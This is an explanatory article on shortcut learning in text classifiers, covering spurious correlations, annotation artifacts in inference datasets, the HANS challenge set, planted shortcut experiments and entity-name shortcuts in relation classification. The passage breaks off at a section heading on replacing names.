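# Shortcut learning in text classifiers and its detection by comparing human and model decision regions

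## Shortcuts and decision regions in text classification

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam, positive or negative review, or one of several news topics. Modern classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled, and they can score well while relying on patterns that have nothing to do with the task. Researchers call this shortcut learning. One way to look for it is to compare the words a person needs to choose a label with the words that are enough to produce the classifier's label.

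*Explaining Relation Classification Models with Semantic Extents* (Klöser, Büsgen and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with two texts, "the wife of one of my friends" and "his wife and one of my friends are coworkers". The task is to classify the relation between "wife" and "one". The two people are married in the first text, while in the second they are coworkers and the wife is married to someone else. A classifier that uses only the words "wife" and "one" gets the same input from both texts, so it must give them the same label, and at least one of its answers is wrong.

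The task in this example is relation classification, in which a system chooses the relation that a sentence expresses between two given mentions of people, places, organisations or other entities, called the arguments. The input is a sentence $s = x_1, \dots, x_n$ of $n$ tokens (words or pieces of words) with two separate spans marked as arguments, and the output is one label from a fixed set $R$. Klöser and colleagues assume that some relation in $R$ always holds, so "none of these" is never the right answer. In relation extraction, the system must also find the mentions first.

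If most sentences that mention a wife alongside another person express a family tie, a rule that assigns the label "family" whenever "wife" appears will usually be right. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. More exactly, a shortcut works on data like the training set but fails when an incidental correlation in that data no longer holds. A spurious correlation is a statistical link in the data, not justified by the task, between a text feature (here, the presence of "wife") and a label, and it exists whether or not any model learns it.

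Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2021), in *Data and its (dis)contents*, distinguish a description of how a task's outputs should relate to its inputs from the set of input–label pairs in a dataset. Only the description determines which grounds for an answer are good. If the task is to identify the relation a sentence expresses, a classifier may answer from the words that state the relation but may not guess from how wives are usually related to other people, even if that guess matches every label in the dataset.

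In comparisons of people with models, a "decision region" is the part of a text that is enough to fix a decider's label, whether the decider is a person or a model. Elsewhere in machine learning, the term usually means the set of all inputs in feature space that receive one label. In the first text, a person's decision region includes at least "wife of one", because "wife" and "one" alone could fit marriage, friendship or shared work. For the classifier that uses only the arguments, the region consists of just those two words. Klöser and colleagues' "semantic extent" is the decision region for relation classification, and they also define it relative to a particular decider.

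### From language model to classifier

A pretrained language model is a neural network that has already learned from a large body of text without task labels. For BERT and RoBERTa, the two that appear most often in work on shortcuts, the training procedure hides some of the words and adjusts the weights until the network predicts them well. BERT was also trained to predict whether one sentence follows another, a task that RoBERTa's training left out, as Du, He and colleagues (2022) note in their survey, *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*. Both models are small by current standards; the two versions of RoBERTa that Klöser and colleagues used have 123 million and 354 million parameters.

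Fine-tuning turns such a model into a classifier. A developer adds a small layer on top that produces one number per label, then continues training on labelled examples, usually letting the weights of the whole network change along with the new layer. In Klöser and colleagues' classifier, the added layer takes the network's final representation of a marker that stands for the whole text and maps it to a score $h_l$, called a logit, for each label $l$. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

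$$P(l) = \frac{\exp(h_l)}{\sum_{k \in R} \exp(h_k)}$$

With three labels and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because they always sum to one, the classifier returns a top label for any input, even two words taken from a sentence. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which for each example is $-\log P(\text{correct label})$. This loss depends only on the probability, not on which words produced it. Two classifiers that predict "family" with equal confidence therefore incur the same loss, even if one relies on "wife" and the other on "wife of one".

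### Why a held-out score can hide a shortcut

Developers normally set aside part of the labelled data before training and measure accuracy on it. If the split is random, the held-out texts are new to the classifier but come from the same source as the training texts. Du and colleagues write this condition as $P_{train}(X,Y) = P_{test}(X,Y)$, where $X$ is the text and $Y$ the label. When the two distributions differ, the test data are out-of-distribution. They might be texts from another newspaper, or sentences written deliberately so that the wife and the friend are colleagues.

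A simple bound shows how little the held-out score can reveal. Take a rule $f$ that follows the sentence and a rule $g$ that follows only the arguments. Their accuracies can differ by no more than the share of texts on which they disagree:

$$|\text{acc}(f) - \text{acc}(g)| \le P(f(X) \ne g(X))$$

Suppose the rules give different labels on 2% of the source, in sentences like the one about coworkers. Then $g$ scores at most about two points lower on the held-out set, a gap easily mistaken for ordinary error. If the source has no such sentences, the scores are identical, and no amount of test data from the same source will distinguish the rules.

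Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy problem where a network classifies pictures as stars or moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network could classify the pictures by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels (the moons were smaller), and all three rules give the same answers on held-out pictures with the same layout. The network had learned to use position, so its accuracy fell to random guessing when the shapes appeared in other places.

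Classifiers learn shortcuts in language too. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that classifiers trained on MNLI, a large dataset for this task, tend to answer "entailment" (implied) whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. This rule is right that "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but it gives the same answer when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge", which is wrong. Four classifiers, including BERT, scored high on MNLI's own test set. On sentence pairs that the researchers constructed to break this rule and two related ones, accuracy was below 10% in most cases, compared with 50% for chance.

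McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, went on to fine-tune BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the starting weights of the added layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 classifiers scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out data, and any two of them agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average. Then came sentences with subject and object swapped, where "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. Accuracy on these ran from 0% to 66.2%. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the variation as a split between classifiers that used syntactic features and classifiers that treated a sentence roughly as an unordered bag of words. A developer with only the held-out scores could not have known which sort they had. (Even the best of the hundred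 got a third of the swaps wrong, so "used syntactic features" is a relative compliment.)

Researchers can measure shortcut learning more cleanly by inserting the spurious correlation themselves. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to separate helpful from unhelpful book reviews. They first corrupted a fifth of the labels at random, then inserted tokens that matched the label 70% of the time in one half of the training data and 90% of the time in the other. On such data, a classifier that judged every review correctly would score about 80%, as would one that used only the inserted tokens. Standard training reached 81.4%. When the tokens always pointed to the wrong label, accuracy dropped to 11.7%, far below chance, so the classifier had mostly learned the tokens. They kept the language model's weights fixed and trained only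 a single layer on top, so the exact figures may not carry over to full fine-tuning.

### A correlation in the data and its use by a model

Since the tokens in that experiment were planted by design, nobody had to ask where to look. With ordinary data it is tempting to search the training set for suspicious correlations and to conclude that the model must use them. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, show why this does not follow. They define a spurious correlation as a label $y$ and an attribute $a$ of the text for which

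$$P(Y = y \mid A = a) \ne P(Y = y)$$

that is, the attribute makes the label more or less likely than it is overall. Taken alone the formula is too generous. The word "dreadful" in a film review satisfies it, though a task of judging sentiment plainly justifies that link, and Ravuru and Srivastava themselves set sentiment words apart on the ground that they are what the task measures. The condition that the task does not justify the link has to come from outside the statistics.

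A classifier may not use a correlation even when it meets both conditions. In MNLI, the word "never" has an odds ratio of 2.86 with the label "contradiction", meaning that the odds of the label are nearly three times as high with the word as without it. This describes the dataset and does not establish whether BERT relies on the word. A stronger pattern, "always" or "every" in the premise together with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, has an odds ratio of 10.01, but when Ravuru and Srivastava edited it out of the texts, they found no reliance on it in either BERT or RoBERTa. Of the ten patterns that had passed their statistical filter, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six, and this held across three training runs. Both models had learned from the same examples, so correlations in the data alone could not have predicted this difference.

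### Plausible and faithful explanations

Explanations of a model's decision have a similar problem. Suppose a tool highlights "wife of one" as the reason a classifier answered "family" for the first text. Most readers would accept that explanation, but it would be false if the classifier had relied on "wife" alone.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. Plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with what people consider good grounds, and faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model actually used. To show how much the two can differ, they imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because the highlighted content words would tell them when to trust the answer, but none of the highlights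 would reflect how the classifier reached it. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a judge relies on an explained prediction of whether someone will reoffend.

Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still calls validating faithfulness an open problem. Human and model decision regions therefore need different evidence. People can identify the human region by saying what they needed to see, but finding the model's region requires running the model on parts of the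 text. A model region that looks strange to a person is not, by itself, a reason to think the method has failed.

### When people need more text than the model

Klöser and colleagues found that the model often gave its final label, with high confidence, after seeing only a sentence's two arguments, when people could not label the sentence until they saw its verb. The model cannot have used the verb in these cases, because the fragment did not contain it. If those labels are also right far more often than chance, the model must be using something else, such as an association between the argument words and the label that it learned in pretraining or fine-tuning.

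This possibility is easy to miss when the scores are good, because people take human-like performance as a sign of a human-like method. Geirhos and colleagues call this mistake the "same strategy assumption". They recount an anecdote about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, even though rats have poor colour vision. The rats were actually smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell.

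Matching regions are weaker evidence against a shortcut than mismatched regions are for one. A classifier may depend on every word a person needs and still combine them by a bad rule, such as matching the words of two sentences and ignoring their order. The comparison is best suited to detecting shortcuts that leave out words a person needs.

A mismatch between human and model decision regions does not prove that the model has learned a shortcut. Klöser and colleagues' annotators often met names of organisations and places that they did not know, many of them from coverage of the war in Iraq. An annotator who does not know a name may need the rest of the sentence to work out that it belongs to a company, which a model could have learned in pretraining. The word "wife" also carries some real information about family ties. A mismatch therefore leaves open whether the model is using information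 that the task permits or a correlation that merely happens to hold in the data.

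## How correlations in training data become shortcuts

### Where the correlations come from

Many of the best-documented correlations come from the people who wrote the data. For SNLI, an older dataset for natural language inference, crowd workers read a photo caption as the premise and wrote three hypotheses: one that was definitely true given the caption ("entailment"), one that might be true ("neutral"), and one that was definitely false ("contradiction"). Workers who did this repeatedly seem to have found quick recipes. For a false hypothesis, they could add a negation or say that everyone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. For one that might be true, they could add a purpose or a cause.

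Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, call such patterns annotation artifacts. They trace some of these artifacts to the example in SNLI's instructions, which paired a caption about two dogs in a field with the true hypothesis "There are animals outdoors". "Animal" and "outdoors" were both among the five words most strongly associated with entailment. Hypothesis length also correlated with the label. Half of the neutral hypotheses had nine or more tokens, while 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer.

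To test how well these habits predict the label, Gururangan and colleagues trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone. The label describes how two sentences relate, so one sentence should give little information about it. Their classifier, fastText, used only single words and pairs of neighbouring words, yet it labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MNLI it scored 53.9% on genres seen in training and 52.3% on new ones, compared with about 35% for the most common label. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) applied the same test to ten datasets, and the hypothesis-only classifier significantly beat the most-common-label baseline on six.

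Gururangan and colleagues then split the test sets into examples that fastText got right ("easy") and wrong ("hard"). The best of three systems that read both sentences scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers conclude that such systems rely heavily on artifacts. The gap alone does not fully support that conclusion, since some examples may be easy for both classifiers for legitimate reasons. The hard set is also skewed. For example, removing the contradictions that contain "no" leaves the word mostly in the other two classes, so it becomes a clue to them.

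Examples written by language models contain similar clues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on these examples. Classifiers trained on one model's examples did much better on other models' examples than on SNLI, which suggests that the models write in similar ways.

In SNLI, writers were given a label and chose words to fit it. Grunenwald and colleagues call such features label-generated and distinguish them from features that arise through confounding or selection bias. In confounding, something else affects both the words and the label. If professional beer critics write more formally and give lower ratings than casual drinkers, formal wording will predict a low rating even though it has no effect on the beer. In selection bias, a text's chance of entering the dataset depends on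 both its words and its label.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, give a simple model of selection. Suppose a word occurs equally often with two labels in an unbiased source. Whenever a worker draws an example in which the word appears with the less expected label, the worker discards it with probability $r$ and draws again. All the examples with the expected label survive, along with a share $1-r$ of the others. Among texts that contain the word, the expected label's share is therefore

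$$\frac{1}{1 + (1-r)} = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

With $r = 0.5$ the share is two thirds. The formula does not depend on the size of the dataset, so collecting more examples in the same way only brings the estimate closer to two thirds. Gardner and colleagues offer the model as an approximation of how biased writing and collection affect the data, not as a claim about how workers really behave.

### Measuring the correlation

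Gardner and colleagues use a standard statistical test to decide whether a word's link with a label is larger than chance would produce. If $n$ texts contain the word, $\hat p$ is the share of them with the label, and $p_0$ is the share expected if the word carried no information, then

$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

The denominator is the standard error, so $z$ counts how many standard errors separate the observed share from the expected one.

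In an invented dataset of 6,000 examples with three equally common labels, a word occurs in 400 texts, 200 of which are contradictions. Then $\hat p = 0.5$, $p_0 = 1/3$, the standard error is about 0.0236, and $z \approx 7.1$. With three labels, the discarding model gives a share of $1/(3-2r)$, so workers could produce the share of 0.5 by discarding half of the texts in which the word appears with either of the other labels.

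The odds ratio measures how strongly the word is linked to contradiction. With the word, the odds of contradiction are 200 to 200, or 1. Without it, they are 1,800 to 3,800, or about 0.47. The odds ratio is therefore about 2.1.

The odds ratio and $z$ can rank words differently. If the word occurred in only 40 texts, 20 of them contradictions, the odds ratio would still be about 2.0 but $z$ would fall to 2.2. In a dataset of 600,000 examples, a common word found in 40,000 texts, 36% of them contradictions, would have an odds ratio of only 1.1 but a $z$ of 11. Testing thousands of words will also produce some large values by chance, so the threshold has to account for the number of tests. Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 words in SNLI and divided their significance level of 0.01 by that number, which puts the threshold at a $z$ of roughly 5.

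A great many words passed the $z$-test. Earlier work had ranked words by how lopsided their labels were, which picks out words like "nobody". The $z$-test also picked out very common words that appear only slightly more often with one label. "For" and "to" had the highest $z$-values for neutral, and "there" had the highest for entailment.

These small correlations seem to affect trained models. Gardner and colleagues gave classifiers single words as input and compared the average probability of each label for the 50 words with the highest $z$ for that label and the 50 with the lowest. For ALBERT (a variant of BERT) fine-tuned on SNLI, the probability was higher for the high-$z$ words by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For RoBERTa fine-tuned on RTE, an inference dataset about a hundredth the size of SNLI, the difference was 2.2 points. Gardner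 and colleagues acknowledge that a single word is a very unusual input, and a model may treat the same word differently inside a sentence.

Counting words misses patterns that involve several words or the relation between two sentences. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore give a language model unlabelled training texts and have it propose surface patterns, each with a short piece of code that checks whether a text contains the pattern. Researchers can then count how often each pattern occurs with each label, just as they would for a word.

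### Predictive words that the task justifies

Gardner and colleagues make the strong assumption that no single feature in a language understanding task should carry information about the label, so any correlation between the two is spurious. In their example, the word "amazing" usually accompanies praise in a film review, but a reader knows that it can be sarcastic or follow "not", and would not label the review from that word alone.

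Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this groups together very different correlations. Suppose "pizza" and "amazing" both correlate with positive sentiment in a set of reviews. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" preserves the sentiment, while changing it to "the pizza was greasy" reverses it. The correlation for "pizza" could also easily disappear among reviewers who dislike pizza, whereas almost any reviewer would use "amazing" as praise.

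He also shows that the premise places a strict condition on the data. In his toy grammar, every sentence has a subject, a verb phrase that may be negated, and an adjective. For the adjectives to carry no information about sentiment, favourable ones must be equally common in favourable and unfavourable sentences. If 90% of the favourable sentences use a word like "delicious", then 90% of the unfavourable ones must also use such a word and negate it. Real restaurant reviews don't follow this pattern. Even in a dataset that did, the adjective would still matter to the meaning, because replacing "delicious" with "disappointing" would still flip the label.

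Gardner and colleagues' data contain a counterexample to their premise. They tested whether a verb and preposition predict what a prepositional phrase attaches to, and for "have" and "of" the attachment was almost always the same. They explain in a footnote that this correlation is not an artifact, because English grammar nearly determines the attachment. Their premise works better as a standard for building a demanding test than as a definition of a spurious correlation. They acknowledge that the word "amazing" is useful if the goal is only to classify reviews accurately.

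Negation is harder to classify. "Not" predicts contradiction in SNLI partly because workers added it to write contradictions, but it also changes what a sentence means. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate features that are irrelevant to the label, such as punctuation in a review, from features whose effect depends on context, such as negation. A good classifier should ignore the punctuation but not the negation, which is necessary but not sufficient for the right answer. In relation classification, "married" is good evidence for a family tie unless something like "never" comes before it. It is much less clear whether the names of the two arguments are good evidence.

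### Why training picks up a correlation

The cross-entropy loss makes none of these distinctions. Take the simplest classifier, which gets a label's score by adding up one weight for each word in the text. If $w_l$ is a word's weight for label $l$, the loss changes with it at the rate

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_l} = \sum_{\text{texts with the word}} \left(P(l) - [y = l]\right)$$

where $[y=l]$ is 1 if the text's label is $l$ and 0 otherwise. Training moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss. At the start, the classifier gives each label a probability of one third. For the invented word, the sum for contradiction is $400/3 - 200 \approx -67$, so training raises that weight, and it lowers the weights for the other two labels, whose sums are about $+33$. The sum for contradiction reaches zero when the average predicted probability over those 400 texts matches the observed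 share of one half.

Only the word's presence, the label and the current prediction enter the formula, so a "not" that makes a sentence false contributes in the same way as a "not" that a hurried worker added out of habit. Using the invented word alone lowers the average loss on its 400 texts only from 1.10 to 1.04, but because training minimizes loss, even a small reduction like this favors using the word.

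The formula also shows how a correlation can go unused. If the classifier already predicts the right labels from the rest of the sentence, $P(l)$ is close to $[y=l]$ and the word's weight hardly changes. In a neural network, the same error term passes back through many layers, so whether the network learns to use the correlation also depends on which features it can already represent easily.

Counterexamples can teach a classifier that a rule fails, but only if there are enough of them. McCoy and colleagues counted the MNLI training examples in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. The correct label was "entailment" in 2,158 of them and something else in 261. A rule that predicts entailment from this word overlap is right for 89% of these examples, and its exceptions make up fewer than one in a thousand of the 392,702 training examples. About half of the exceptions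 (133) have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as when the premise is "I don't care" and the hypothesis is "I care". A classifier can handle those by adding a second crude rule about negation while keeping the word-overlap rule.

McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a challenge set of 30,000 sentence pairs made from templates, to break the word-overlap rule. That rule or one of two narrower ones gives the right answer for half the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. One narrower rule assumes that a premise implies any unbroken stretch of its words, and the other assumes that it implies any complete phrase or clause inside it. On the pairs where the rules fail, BERT scored 16% for word overlap, 4% for unbroken stretches and 16% for complete phrases or clauses.

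People also find these sentences harder than MNLI's, but they do not make the same errors as the models. Crowd workers scored 77% where the rules gave the wrong answer and 75% where they gave the right one. These scores leave out 105 of the 200 participants, whom McCoy and colleagues excluded for getting simple control questions wrong. Three linguists averaged 97%.

McCoy and colleagues then retrained BERT on MNLI with 30,000 HANS-like examples added, about 8% of MNLI's size. Accuracy rose to about 100% on every part of HANS and stayed at about 84% on MNLI. BERT could evidently learn to tell the cases apart, but MNLI alone contained too little evidence for the distinction. It is less clear how well this learning generalized. In one run, the added data included passive sentences that did not imply the hypothesis but none that did. BERT then got 0% on the omitted kind, probably because it had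 learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise means "not implied".

### Occurrence, style and concept shortcuts

Most early examples of shortcuts came from natural language inference, and most of those involve particular words or word overlap. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) describe three broader types in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*. An occurrence shortcut depends on a particular term, any of its synonyms, or any member of a category such as city names. A style shortcut depends on how formal the text is or whose writing it resembles. A concept shortcut depends on a subject the text discusses, or on an opinion about one subject that happens to match the label for another.

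The researchers planted each type of shortcut in existing datasets. In Yelp reviews, for example, they added "honestly" to none of the one-star reviews, a quarter of the two-star reviews, and so on up to all of the five-star reviews. For a style shortcut, they had a large language model rewrite the texts in the manner of Shakespeare or Hemingway, depending on the label. For a concept shortcut, they added remarks about aroma or appearance to beer reviews labeled by their mouthfeel rating. They then tested each trained classifier on one set with the planted pattern and another with the pattern reversed or rearranged.

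The table shows the drop in macro F1 between the two test sets. Macro F1 is a score from 0 to 100 that combines missed cases and false alarms and counts every label equally. A classifier that did not use the planted feature would have a drop near zero.

| Planted feature | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence: "honestly" (Yelp) | 31.0 | 4.2 | 56.2 | 9.9 |
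| Occurrence: country or city name (Yelp) | 33.4 | 4.3 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| Style: formal or casual (Yelp) | 21.5 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 25.1 |
| Style: Shakespeare or Hemingway (emotions) | 45.1 | 31.3 | 34.0 | 36.7 |
| Concept: aroma or appearance discussed (beer) | 12.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Concept: opinion of aroma matches label (beer) | 21.1 | 2.5 | 8.9 | 22.6 |

BERT lost more than ten points in all twelve combinations of dataset and shortcut that Zhou and colleagues tried. The city and country names in the test sets did not appear in training, so BERT had learned something about the category, not just memorised a list.

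Style shortcuts can be hard to detect by comparing decision regions. A test that removes words from the text has a good chance of exposing a shortcut that depends on a single planted word, such as "honestly". But formality runs through the whole review, so a classifier that uses it may need as many words as a careful reader before its label settles.

### Generative and discriminative classifiers

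The classifiers discussed so far are discriminative, meaning they learn the probability of a label given a text, $P(Y \mid X)$. A generative classifier learns how likely each text is under each label and chooses the label with the highest $P(X \mid Y)P(Y)$. Some recent work, mostly on images, had reported that generative classifiers avoid shortcuts. Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) tested this on text in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML. They found that generative classifiers relied on shortcuts when the incidental feature was easy to pick up.

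Kasa and colleagues began with artificial numerical data in which an incidental feature matched the label 90% of the time. They trained two small networks, with 17,410 and 18,440 parameters, on the same data with the same procedure. The discriminative network did better than the generative one, both overall and in the worst group, meaning the combination of label and incidental feature with the lowest accuracy. Their explanation is that a generative classifier has to model everything in the input that varies with the label, so an example that breaks the usual pattern looks improbable under its true label, whereas a discriminative classifier can leave out whatever it does not need.

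One experiment used film reviews rewritten so that positive ones were mostly in Gen Z slang and negative ones mostly in Shakespearean English. When style matched sentiment 90% of the time, worst-group accuracy was about 27% for BERT and close to zero for GPT-2 used generatively. The paper also reports an overall accuracy of about 90% for both models. That is hard to reconcile with a test set that mixes the styles evenly, because misclassifying every review in one of four equal groups would cap accuracy at 75%. BERT and GPT-2 also differ in architecture and pretraining, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the generative method.

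The last test used CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not, in which mentions of groups such as Muslims or gay people correlate with the label. With about 120 million parameters and training from scratch, BERT had a worst-group accuracy of 42.2% and generative GPT-2 had 36.7%. A GPT-2 that was given the comment and then predicted the label as the next token reached 54.0%. Since this version was also trained to predict text, how a model produces its label seems to matter as much as its training objective. Among pretrained versions, the next-token GPT-2 lost this advantage, scoring 40.6% to BERT's 44.8%.

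### Which of two features a model learns

In all of these datasets, the incidental feature matched the label imperfectly or a better feature was also available. When two features both match the label perfectly, a model can reach the same loss using either, so what it learns depends on the model and the training procedure. Recent experiments tested this case with the language model Qwen3-1.7B. In one, the model was fine-tuned to distinguish Spanish passages containing code from English passages of ordinary prose. When given Spanish prose and English passages containing code, it classified them by language.

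The experimenters repeated this for 663 pairs drawn from 37 features and found that one number per feature, its "feature strength", predicts most of the results. If features $A$ and $B$ have strengths $s_A$ and $s_B$, the model's average log-odds in favour of $A$ on the conflicting texts is roughly $s_A - s_B$, much as the difference between two chess ratings predicts the result of a match. When the strengths were fitted to all the pairs except one, the model favoured the stronger feature in the remaining pair 92.4% of the time. The language of the passage and spelling with digits in place of letters were among the strongest features, while the weakest included whether the passage contained false claims and whether it flattered a user by agreeing with a mistake.

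Counterexamples helped here too, and their number mattered more than their share of the data. After a whole third combination, such as English code, was added and labelled by the weaker feature, the model got the fourth combination right in 69% of pairs. It usually failed when the two features differed greatly in strength. Language models wrote most of the passages, and AI agents did much of the coding with only spot checks. The write-up gives about an 80% chance that the overall picture is right and says that at least one of its conclusions is probably wrong.

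### Whether larger models rely less on shortcuts

Larger models are sometimes less affected by shortcuts, but not reliably. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the Llama models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, had a smaller drop in score than BERT in 33 of 36 comparisons. Some of that difference may reflect weaker learning overall. Llama 2 7B's score dropped only 4.2 points on "honestly", but its score with the pattern intact was 51.4, compared with BERT's 62.5. Comparing Llama 2 7B with Llama 2 13B is fairer because they belong to the same family, and the 13B model had the bigger drop in at least eight of twelve settings. Zhou and colleagues suggest that more capable models may also be better at picking up subtle incidental features.

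In Kasa and colleagues' results on CivilComments, the gains from larger models level off early. BERT's worst-group accuracy rose from 38.1% at 3 million parameters to 43.3% at 30 million, then slipped to 42.2% at 120 million. Generative GPT-2's steeper rise, from 0% to 36.7%, is misleading because the smallest version had probably learned no shortcut at all. Its overall accuracy (88.6%) and F1 (0.833) are what a classifier would get by calling every comment non-toxic.

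The feature-strength experiments included larger and more recent models, though none of the biggest commercial ones. Feature rankings in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and a 32-billion-parameter version correlated at 0.82, so the same features tended to win at both sizes. In the newer Qwen3.6-27B, features such as false claims and especially harmful advice became more competitive. Stating the intended feature in the prompt during fine-tuning also worked better at that size, even for false claims.

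## Entity names as a shortcut in relation classification

When the arguments in relation classification are names, a classifier can get several kinds of clue from them without using the rest of the sentence.

### What an entity mention gives away

An entity's name usually indicates its type. *More Data, More Relations, More Context and More Openness* (Han, Gao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "JFK International Airport". An airport can't have a spouse or a religion, so the name alone rules out many relations.

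Many people could name a relation between famous entities such as "SpaceX" and "Elon Musk" without reading a sentence about them, and a language model may have learned the same fact in pretraining. But a sentence that mentions both may not state that fact. Peng, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Context or Names?*, point out that "Elon Musk answers reporters' questions on a SpaceX press conference" expresses no clear relation between the two.

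Finally, a name may occur more often with some labels than others in a particular dataset. TACRED, a widely used dataset, has 106,264 English sentences and 42 labels. In its training set, Peng and colleagues found "Bank of America Corp." only in sentences labelled "no relation". BERT predicted "no relation" when tested on a sentence about the bank's acquisition of Countrywide Financial.

A careful reader may use an entity's type and often needs it. TACRED has separate labels for the city, state and country where a person lives, and sometimes only the place name shows which label is correct. Using the label frequencies, however, amounts to answering without reading the sentence, since nothing about Bank of America makes it unlikely to buy a company.

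Whether a reader may use remembered facts depends on the task. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) call a label evidentially valid only if the text supports it, so a true label can still be invalid. By that standard, "founder" is the wrong label for the press conference sentence. But some datasets count such labels as correct. The labels in NYT-10 and Wiki-Distant come from distant supervision, in which a program finds sentences that mention two entities from a knowledge base and labels them with the relation recorded there. As Han and colleagues explain, this can give "Bill Gates retired from Microsoft" the label "founder". Scoring against that label marks a careful reader wrong and favors a classifier that remembers who founded Microsoft.

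### Training on names or context alone

Han and colleagues (first four rows of the table) and Peng and colleagues (last four) both compared classifiers' scores on whole sentences, on sentences with both names masked, and on the two names alone. The classifier is BERT except on NYT-10 and Wiki-Distant, where it is an older convolutional network. All scores are out of 100, but the measures differ between rows, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

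| Dataset and measure | Whole sentence | Names masked | Names only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki80, accuracy | 86.1 | 73.4 | 76.3 |
| TACRED, F1 | 66.6 | 55.4 | 41.2 |
| NYT-10, area under the curve | 34.9 | 21.6 | 18.5 |
| Wiki-Distant, area under the curve | 22.2 | 14.5 | 17.3 |
| Wiki80, accuracy | 91.3 | 81.0 | 78.1 |
| TACRED, F1 | 68.3 | 57.0 | 46.6 |
| SemEval, F1 | 87.1 | 79.8 | 67.7 |
| ChemProt, F1 | 79.2 | 77.7 | 46.3 |

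Wiki80 has 80 relations, so random guessing would be right about 1% of the time, yet classifiers given only the entity names were right over 76% of the time in both papers. Han and colleagues were surprised that names did better than context on Wiki80 and Wiki-Distant. Peng and colleagues found that context did better on Wiki80, so the order seems to depend on details of the classifier. The labelling method could explain the Wiki-Distant result, because each label records a fact about the pair of entities that the sentence may not state.

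A names-only score measures how much the names could tell a classifier, not what the classifier uses when it has the whole sentence.

Peng and colleagues replaced each name with its type, such as "person" or "date". BERT then scored 68.6 on TACRED, compared with 68.3 with the names, and correctly classified 95.7% of the sentences it had classified correctly with the names. They conclude that most of the useful information in a name is its type. However, when BERT was given only the types, without the rest of the sentence, it scored 27.7, almost 19 points lower than with only the names. Names therefore hold other predictive information, though it adds little to the overall score when the rest of the sentence is available.

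The near tie may also reflect gains and losses that cancel out. BERT made the Bank of America error with the names, but with only entity types it could no longer identify "Ruben" and "Ruben van Assouw" as the same boy, because both had become "person".

Names matter more when there is little training data. With 1% of TACRED's training set, BERT scored 22.0 from names alone and 21.1 from whole sentences. With 10%, it scored 43.3 from names alone and 44.6 from context alone. Using the full training set raised the names-only score by another 3.3 points and the context-only score by 12.4. This suggests that a classifier learns to use names from relatively few examples and needs many more to learn how sentences express relations.

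Peng and colleagues also examined sentences that BERT got right as a whole but wrong from context alone. They sampled 10% of these errors, removed the mislabelled sentences and sorted the rest by hand:

- In 42%, the context had a clear pattern that the context-only classifier missed, as in "Jacinto Suarez, Nicaraguan deputy to the Central American Parliament".
- In 31%, even a person could not have told the relation without the names. One sentence called Laura Silsby the leader of "the Baptist group", where the masked word "Baptist" was her religion.
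- In 27%, masking made the sentence ambiguous. When "Iraq" was masked in "transferred to Camp Hope, Iraq", the classifier chose state of residence over country.

In the last two groups, the names supplied evidence that a reader would also need. In the first, Peng and colleagues suspect that the whole-sentence classifier used the names to make up for poor interpretation of the context. This is plausible, but masking also removed the entity types, and they do not report results on these sentences for the classifier given both context and types. Some of the 42% may therefore reflect legitimate use of entity types.

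### Replacing the names

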